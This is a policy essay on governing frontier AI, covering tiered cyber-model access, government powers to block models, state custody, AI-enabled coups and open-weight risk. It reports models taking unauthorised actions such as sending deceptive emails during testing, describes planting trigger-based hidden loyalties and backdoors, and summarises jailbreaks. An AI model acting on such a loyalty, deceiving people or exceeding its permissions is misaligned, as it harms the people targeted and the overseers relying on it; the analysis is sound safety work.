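In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and, under Project Glasswing, gave it to organisations that could fix such flaws. Named partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic widened the group on 2 June, partly for European organisations that had felt left out.

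Access to Glasswing therefore depended on an organisation's role, and Anthropic decided who qualified. This makes sense if the aim is to fix as much widely used software as possible before attackers have a similar model. When Microsoft fixes Windows, it protects customers who don't need access to Mythos themselves. But a hospital that runs specialised software from a small supplier benefits little unless that supplier is also a partner.

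OpenAI relies more on checking identities. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, individual security workers can verify who they are, and companies can apply for whole teams. A narrower group gets a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Checking identities can admit many more defenders than a list of partners, including people at small firms. It is also easier to fool, since someone with a verified identity may still intend harm, and an attacker can take over an approved account.

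OpenAI also began with a limited release for GPT-5.6. In September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety framework. It sells the public a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gives only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

Such tiers are only as effective as the safeguards between them. Anyone who finds a reliable jailbreak of the public version gets some of the capabilities that OpenAI or Anthropic meant to reserve for approved users. Officials reportedly feared this with Fable 5.

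### How long a head start helps

Tiers are useful only until attackers get an equally good model elsewhere. For hacking, UK AISI put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months. Suppose the partners with access fix half of their remaining serious flaws every two months. They will have fixed 75% after four months and about 91% after seven. By then, an organisation may have fixed hardly any of the flaws that only such a model can find if neither it nor its suppliers had access.

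So a government that wants tiers to protect the public has to spread access, or at least the resulting fixes, quickly. The June order addresses this by directing CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to confirm software flaws, decide which are most urgent and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse may matter more than the access, because a small water company with no security staff can install an update but would not know how to use Mythos.

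Foreign defenders have less assurance of access. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies in the United States and allied countries use much of the same software, and an attacker who breaks into a German supplier may reach its American customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, warns that privileged American access will push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

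### Giving governments the power to block

All these American arrangements depend on a company's consent. Several proposals would let a government stop a release or order a model off the market, and one law already in force does so.

| Scheme | Who could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June order and framework | Nobody | In use since August 2026, unpublished |
| White House accord | The company itself | Signed 29 September; first deadlines 31 December |
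| Senate draft | The government, with a right to challenge it in court | No text published; talks had stalled by 29 September |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | In circulation among lawmakers since October |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, within the EU | Enforcement powers in force since 2 August 2026 |

The Senate draft came from talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would cover only the most advanced models and require their developers to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask for proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators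 Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and the bill would override state AI laws, a step Democrats have largely resisted. By the end of September it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

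House members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act over the summer. It would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework and require internal risk management and independent evaluation. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge so that outsiders can question it, unlike the NSA. The bill was still before Congress in late October. Three Senate Democrats led by Mark Warner introduced a separate bill that month, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

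Anthropic wrote its own draft bill, which it confirmed on 16 October. Under the draft, the US government could block a model only to prevent imminent large-scale harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report such a risk within 72 hours. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could halt a model on its own.

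Anthropic has an obvious interest in that last part, which would have prevented the June order that shut down Fable 5. The jailbreak would probably not have met the standard either, if Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do the same things. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The important difference between the Senate's and Anthropic's drafts is whether a model stays available while officials and the company argue over it. If officials can block a model without going to court, it presumably stays off the market while the company sues, and a few months of litigation could outlast its commercial life. But a dangerous model stays in use until officials win in court if they need a judge's approval to block it. A sensible compromise would let officials suspend a model for a few days in an emergency,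 then require a judge's approval to extend the suspension.

The word "imminent" causes a different problem, because evaluators can often show that a model would help someone make a biological weapon but can rarely show that someone is about to use it. A judge who read the word strictly might let such a model stay on sale until the evidence came too late to prevent harm.

The EU's law requires developers to notify the Commission when a model passes the computing threshold and to assess and reduce its risks, but they don't need approval before release. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model directly or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU, and fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can't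 stop the company from selling or running the model outside the EU. RUSI contrasts the published legal basis for these powers with the American order's classified threshold. But American developers are wary of giving the AI Office much access, because it can also penalise them.

### Secret rules and chosen partners

On 9 September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. They objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The White House had not published the framework by the next day, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

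Officials have good reason to keep the test itself secret, because developers could train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on questions they had seen, and a detailed list of successful attacks would help attackers. But those reasons do not justify hiding which kinds of model the review covers, how long officials have, or how they choose trusted partners. Even the companies at the August meeting had to rely on memory, because officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text.

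The secrecy also gives large companies an advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. These developers face fewer obstacles because the framework does not cover them, but some worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have the government's approval. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Published rules that let them do so would address much of their complaint.

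Favouritism is a more serious danger. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over the military use of its models, and Anthropic had sued. The order gives companies that officials reject no new right to challenge the decision in court.

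Officials also didn't follow a settled procedure in June. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon took its concerns about Fable 5 to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it, and that Anthropic then had 90 minutes to take its models down. A company with weaker connections to senior officials might have got no response.

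A private company that chooses partners alone has its own conflicts of interest. Anthropic could favour good customers over useful defenders, and several Glasswing partners sell competing AI or security products. Neither Anthropic nor the government has to explain a refusal. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would help in both cases without revealing what is in the classified test.

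### Models in use before any review

A review before public release can come months after a company starts using a model internally. At a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face attack to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. The American framework would limit staff access during the 30-day preview, but the preview is for nearly finished models, so the framework would not cover the earlier months of internal use.

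Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them. She points out that companies eager to launch a model will press anyone testing it just before release to hurry. Quarterly assessments would relieve that pressure. They could still miss a model that a company trains and starts using between assessments, since the best model typically stays the best for only seven weeks.

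Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and follow its models through training, could close that gap. American bank regulators similarly keep examiners at the largest banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators for the whole industry and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. This goes further than the accord, whose outside auditor could satisfy the text by visiting occasionally and checking that the right controls exist.

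How much embedded evaluators achieve will depend on their access and independence. RUSI notes that developers and evaluators do not agree on what "adequate" access means, and the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. At a minimum, evaluators would need to use the newest internal models without the usual filters, read the logs of agents at work and talk to staff privately. Anthropic's draft bill requires that evaluators' fees not depend on the result, but a company that chooses, pays and can dismiss its evaluators still has considerable influence over them. A regulator could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry.

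Giving more outsiders access also creates more ways for weights to leak, although evaluators can do most of this work through a restricted interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. Testing itself carries risks too. When UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key cyber safeguards switched off, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. A contractor's mistake during another test let a Meta model break into a company's systems. Evaluators need isolated machines and live monitoring at least as much as developers do.

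Finally, evaluators need to report to someone outside the company, because its managers can ignore warnings that only they receive, as they could ignore their own safety staff. Requiring evaluators to inform a government agency within days would make that harder, if the agency has technical staff who can judge the warning and the legal power to act on it.

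## Government custody, takeover and shared control

An agency that receives an evaluator's warning may still have to persuade a company or a judge to act on it. A government with custody of the weights, meaning that it holds them itself or directs the people who do, could act alone. The table orders forms of custody by how much control passes to the state.

| Option | What the state gains | Nearest real example |
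|---|---|---|
| A copy on government machines | It can run the model on secret work unobserved | OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos, 2025 |
| Contract terms | It decides what it may use the model for | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, 2026 |
| Compelled supply | It gets service from an unwilling company | A threat against Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Direction of a company | It decides what the company builds and whom it serves | American railways, 1917 to 1920 |
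| Ownership | A share of the profits, and votes if the shares carry them | The US stake in Intel, 2025 |
| A single national project | The weights, the chips and the staff | None in AI; the Manhattan Project for the atomic bomb |

### A copy on government machines

On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. Scientists at all three American nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine. In January 2025, Los Alamos had described the plan as installing OpenAI's models, while OpenAI, in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, promised only to "deploy" one. The difference in wording could matter because a laboratory can run a model without being able to copy or change its weights.

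A copy of this kind lets the government ask secret questions without the developer seeing them, and the developer can't cut it off remotely. The developer can still sell the same model to everyone else. The copy also becomes outdated as newer models are released. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos made its announcement about o3.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic kept little control over the model because it could not see how the Pentagon used it and its limits on use existed only in the contract. Two of those limits, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, caused the dispute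 between the company and the Pentagon.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

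Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

In March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's measures in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand, and that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon no longer defended its original claim that Anthropic could access Claude after installation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*,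 objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

The Pentagon won the other case, over the second designation, which rests on a broader 2018 law. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk because of what it does to a product, even if its motives are good. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority replied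 that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The two rulings are compatible on the technical point. Once Claude Gov is on government machines, Anthropic can't switch it off or alter it. But a military that wants a model near the frontier needs a new version every few months, and whoever trains that version decides how it behaves.

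In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the 2018 law as covering deliberate, deceptive tampering, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology industry group, likewise complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. These are serious objections. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, which even Lin said it was free to do. The designation goes further by stopping other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, although this ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

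On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (petition quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by late November.

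### Memorandum 11

Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

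The memorandum directs agencies to buy the most advanced models from several suppliers, and allows them to build their own where commercial ones don't fit. It also calls for a plan for highly secure computing sites, and for the government to help willing companies vet staff and protect data centres. It doesn't order agencies to take over any developer. A government that followed all of this would have several current models on its own machines and little need to own a company.

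The White House's National Security Presidential Memorandum on AI forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech, but it leaves agency heads responsible for compliance and gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's references to civil liberties lip service.

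### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 and has to renew most of it periodically. The act lets the president require a company to accept a contract that promotes national defence and to fill it before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which could mean reserving some of an AI company's chips for defence work. Wilfully refusing to comply is a crime. The act also lets the government demand information. Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report large training runs and how they protected the resulting weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

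Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act. If he had, he could probably have made Anthropic keep supplying Claude Gov and serve the Pentagon first. It is much less clear whether he could have removed the two restrictions. The act's regulations let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions applied. The government could have answered that the restrictions existed only in the contract, so it was asking for a product Anthropic already made.

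That answer works less well for restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model. An order to remove those would require new research, and Anthropic would probably argue that it also violated the First Amendment by forcing it to express something it objects to. An order to hand over the weights for the government to retrain raises the question of whether the government can demand something Anthropic doesn't sell to anyone. Courts have not settled any of these issues.

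The Defense Production Act can't be used to seize a company. Its original version let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to take over an AI company would need a new law, and the Constitution would require fair compensation.

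### Direction, ownership and a national project

Governments have run private companies without owning them. In December 1917 President Wilson took control of the American railways. The government ran them until March 1920 and paid the owners for their use. Similar control over an AI developer would let officials decide which models it trains, where it stores the weights and which customers get the chips. No government has taken such control of a frontier developer. In the closest case, the order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5, the company afterwards made promises to officials.

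Ownership can bring surprisingly little control. In 2025 the United States invested $8.9 billion in the chip maker Intel for about 9.9% of its shares and no seat on the board. When TIME asked Trump about similar stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5%. At the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking in its next funding round, that stake would be worth

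0.05 × $1.4 trillion = $70 billion

but without special voting rights it would not let the government decide anything about the weights. By contrast, when Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government obtained a "golden share", which gives it a veto over decisions such as closing plants. A golden share in an AI company could carry a veto over moving weights abroad.

Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) attacks such stakes as hypocritical. A more practical objection is that they give the government a reason to regulate the company leniently. A state that owns $70 billion of OpenAI's shares loses money if it orders an unsafe model off the market.

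In full nationalization, the state owns the developers or merges their work into one project. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected some form of American government project by 2027 or 2028. Buying OpenAI alone at that valuation would cost about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. Google's AI work would be hard to separate from its other products, and declaring a national project would also make foreign sabotage more likely.

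Some researchers therefore expect "soft nationalization", in which a government adds partial controls one at a time. The government might vet staff, restrict customers, reserve chips, classify some research and place people on boards, while shareholders still own the company. The United States has already used or started several such measures, including the preview before release, the export letters and Memorandum 11. Together, these measures can give officials most of what they want and cost much less than buying the company, and officials can drop any that work badly.

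Critics usually object that this forecast treats the legal and financial obstacles to a takeover as fixed. If officials became convinced that superintelligence was close, Congress could pass a law and find the money quickly, as governments do in wartime. A drawback of soft nationalization is that each measure may look modest, so a government could end up directing a company without any legislature having voted to allow it.

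### The case for state custody

Supporters of custody often cite security first, because a company would need a state's help to reach SL5. But a government can provide that help without holding the weights, as Memorandum 11 proposes. Governments also lose secrets. In 2017 the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and within weeks criminals and states used one of them in attacks that damaged hospitals and companies around the world.

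Accountability is a better argument for government control. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but voters didn't choose Sam Altman or Dario Amodei. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a society can't leave to oligarchs. However, voters can judge only what they know about, and a national project would probably be highly classified. The Pentagon wanted no limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance beyond those already in law, and the public learned this largely because a private company could refuse and say so.

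A government that depends on a few suppliers is also in a weak bargaining position. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the United States relies on a technology it did not design, can't replicate and can't easily stop using. Holding weights with the right to fine-tune them would improve the government's position somewhat, but it would still need someone to train the next model. Buying from several companies that want its business gives it much of the same benefit. The Pentagon, for example, had alternatives when it dropped Claude.

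Opponents of government control worry about how governments would use it. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of goals such as safety and security. That history doesn't show that the calls are wrong this time. People who expect AI to be extremely powerful raise a stronger objection, that giving such power to any small group is dangerous.

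### AI-enabled coups

Someone who wants to seize a country illegally has always needed other people. Soldiers must follow orders, officials must carry out decrees and engineers must keep the lights on, and any of them may refuse. Suppose a coup needs n people and each refuses with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If each person a plot needs has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 8% with 50 people and 77% with five. AI that could do the work of the other 45 would therefore greatly improve the plotters' odds. Real refusals are not independent, because people watch what others do, but needing fewer people would still make a refusal less likely.

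This is the starting point of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They identify three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- AI systems could be openly loyal to the head of an institution. A president might insist that military AI obey him personally, so that it has no duty to the law.
- AI systems could have hidden loyalties. They would appear to serve everyone but act for one person when it mattered.
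- A few people could have exclusive access to the best AI. They could use it to plan, hack, persuade or design weapons before anyone else knew what it could do.

Someone in charge of training could create a hidden loyalty by adding examples in which the model behaves normally until it recognises a certain situation, then helps whoever it secretly serves. Nobody could find the loyalty by reading the weights. If the model later helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

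Experiments support parts of this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The trigger and response were both simple, but helping with a coup over several months would require a far more flexible disposition, which nobody has publicly demonstrated.

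There is also some experimental evidence that hidden loyalties can be detected. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a secret goal. The three teams that could study the weights and the training data found the goal, and the team with only hosted access did not. So a government or an outside auditor that can only send prompts to a model is much less likely to find a hidden loyalty.

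Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, and put matching limits into government contracts. They want several independent groups to test whether models follow these rules and to audit the models for hidden loyalties. Good security against insiders would make it harder to plant a hidden loyalty in a model or obtain a version without safeguards. They also recommend that developers tell outsiders what their models can do and how they are using their chips, and share the best capabilities with several independent bodies.

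They recommend that governments have technical staff in the legislature as well as the executive, buy military AI from several suppliers, and prohibit any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. They also recommend avoiding a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

Memorandum 11 follows some of this advice and conflicts with some of it. Using several suppliers makes it harder for one hidden loyalty to spread through the whole military, and the ban on unapproved changes stops a company from secretly adding one through an update. But the proposed safeguards also include limits on use that a company writes into its contract, and the Pentagon has treated a company that insisted on two such limits as a security risk. If companies may not set these limits, the duty to refuse unlawful orders has to come from the model's training, the people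 who give it orders, and courts and legislators who know what the model is doing.

### Is private control any safer?

The head of an AI company could attempt several of the same things. Company leaders have the best opportunity to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, because their staff train the models, and they have exclusive access to new ones for months before release. Their boards may not restrain them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

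A company has no army or police, however, and a government can arrest its managers. It would become a serious threat to the state mainly if the armed forces and ministries relied on its models, since a hidden loyalty in those models could turn the state's own systems against it. A head of government already commands soldiers and officials, and mainly needs them to obey. Exclusive AI is therefore more immediately useful to someone who already holds office, especially if the law gives them emergency powers.

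The OpenAI episode also shows how much power employees have while a company can't operate without them. If AI takes over most of their work, a threat to resign will matter much less, whether they work for a company or a ministry. Staff would then protect the public mainly by reporting what they see, and they would need legal protection to do so.

Private control is probably safer than a single national project as long as several companies have comparable models and the state can inspect them. It loses most of that advantage if one company pulls far ahead, or if its leaders and the government's leaders work together in secret. A national project would put the weights, the chips and the use of force under one chain of command from the start. Security measures against foreign spies would also keep out most of the people who might notice a plot. Restricting access to the weights as much as some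 of RAND's experts wanted would leave very few people able to object.

### An international project

Several states could instead hold weights jointly. One common model is CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, where each member state has one vote in the governing council. CERN shows that governments can jointly pay for machines that none would build alone. But its founding treaty excludes military work and requires it to publish its results, so its members have little to steal from each other. A joint AI project would have to protect its most valuable product, the weights, from its own members' spies.

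Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, may be a better model. The United States led it from 1964 and started with about 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed the largest member's share plus at least 12.5 percentage points, initially about 73.5%. The United States could therefore block any important decision but could not pass one without some partners. This arrangement might appeal to a country that leads in AI, because the country would keep most of the control while its allies got a guaranteed share of the benefits. Such a guarantee would have reassured the European governments alarmed by the Fable 5 order. China would be unlikely to accept a minority vote in an American project, so this model suits allies better than rivals.

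Votes matter only if members can enforce them, and weights are easy to copy. If the project stored its weights in Virginia, the American government could seize the building. Members could put complete copies in several countries, but then each host could run the model alone.

### Requiring several parties to consent

Cryptography offers a partial answer. The project can encrypt the weights and divide the key so that a set number of members must cooperate to use it. The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, turns the key into a point on a curve. If any two members should be enough, the curve is a straight line

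f(x) = s + ax

where s is the key and a is a random number. Each member gets one point on the line. A single point says nothing about s, because a line through it can cross the axis anywhere, but two points fix the line and reveal s. A scheme that requires k members uses a curve that k points determine.

A higher k makes theft harder but makes it easier for members to block legitimate use. Suppose there are five members, and a thief has a 10% chance of getting any one member's share. The thief succeeds about 0.9% of the time if three shares are enough, and 0.001% of the time if all five are needed. But if each member also has a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate request, the request fails about 0.9% of the time when three shares are needed and 41% of the time when all five are. These figures assume that members act independently, which close allies often don't.

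Dividing the key protects only the encrypted file. If the members rebuild the key on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can keep the weights and use them without the other members' approval. To prevent this, the key would have to go directly to chips with the encrypted processing described earlier, and a government with physical access and plenty of time might still break the chips' protection. Members could also divide the model itself, so that each country runs some of the layers, but a member might then rebuild the missing layers through further training.

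Members could also require joint consent for changes. The chips would run a new version only if enough members had signed it. This would stop one member from secretly retraining the model, but the others still wouldn't know whether a version they were about to sign had a hidden loyalty. To check, they would need to inspect the training data and watch the training run, which would reveal the methods that the leading member most wants to protect.

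### The failure of the Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines onwards. The authority would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first, and insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement it was never put into effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

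Much of the disagreement was about who would take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb project while the Americans still had a monopoly. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviets. Neither government trusted the other enough to go first, and Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb.

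An agreement on AI weights would face the same problem with the order of steps. Compliance would also be harder to check, because inspectors can look for uranium mines and enrichment plants but cannot prove that a country has deleted its last copy of a file that fits on a portable drive. The lag between developers is short, so a leader who is six months ahead gives up less than the Americans would have in 1946, when their monopoly had three years to run. But a follower who expects to catch up in six months has little reason to accept a minority vote.

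An agreement would therefore have a better chance if it left existing weights where they are and covered only future models and the large concentrations of chips needed to train them, since inspectors can count chips. Each side could open a few data centres to inspectors at a time, so that neither had to disarm first. Even this would require the leading government to direct its own companies beforehand, because it can't make promises to another state about weights it doesn't control.

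## What is gained and lost when frontier weights are published

A company or government that withholds weights can publish them later, but nobody can undo publication. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them, monitor their use or stop people from removing the model's safeguards. In return, anyone with enough chips can run the model cheaply, privately and without permission.

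Because publication is final, there can be good reason to wait. Suppose publishing a model would bring benefits worth $100 million a month, but there is a 1% chance that it has an undiscovered ability that would cause $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

so it would be worth waiting up to ten months if testing during that time would reveal the danger. If testing would not reveal it, or if attackers could do the same harm with other tools, waiting would only cost money. These numbers are invented, and most of the real dispute is about how much of the harm would happen anyway.

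### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues established the usual way to frame this question in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define marginal risk as the extra harm that open models make possible beyond what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. If 50 of 1,000 people attempting a crime would succeed without the published model and 60 would succeed with it, publication is responsible for ten crimes.

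Kapoor and colleagues propose that researchers estimate the marginal risk of publishing weights by first specifying the threat, the risk that already exists and the defences against it. Researchers would then look for evidence of added harm, assess how easily defences could adapt, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most did not contain enough evidence to estimate the marginal risk.

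Many demonstrations still don't compare the model with tools criminals already have. CBS News reports that the security firm Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to drop its restrictions, after which the model produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents. It also created a second assistant with even fewer restrictions. This is good evidence that the safeguards were weak. But Mindgard's account, as reported, includes no comparison with a search engine or a jailbroken closed model, so it provides little evidence of how much the model would add to a criminal's abilities.

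A fair assessment of the risk from publishing a model's weights compares that model with what a criminal could otherwise get, such as a closed model with working safeguards, an older open model or a hired hacker. Claude Mythos 5 may be far better at hacking than any open model, but a criminal can't simply buy access to it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability at all, or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. Even if a restriction only makes a capability harder to get, it can be worthwhile, because many would-be attackers have little skill or patience and would give up.

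Measuring each release against the last one can also hide a large increase in risk. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 5% over what was already available, the total rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although every developer can truthfully say that its model added little. A government should therefore also compare new models with what was available on a fixed date.

The US government's main study of the subject is now mostly of historical interest. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the Biden administration to monitor the risks of publishing weights rather than restrict publication. One chapter, *Geopolitical Considerations*, warned that hostile countries could learn from American open models such as Meta's Llama 2 and use them for military and intelligence work. Today the best open models are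 Chinese, and they can do much longer tasks than any model NTIA could examine. NTIA's advice to keep collecting evidence is still sound, but its judgement that the evidence did not justify restrictions was about the models of 2024.

### Do safeguards survive modification?

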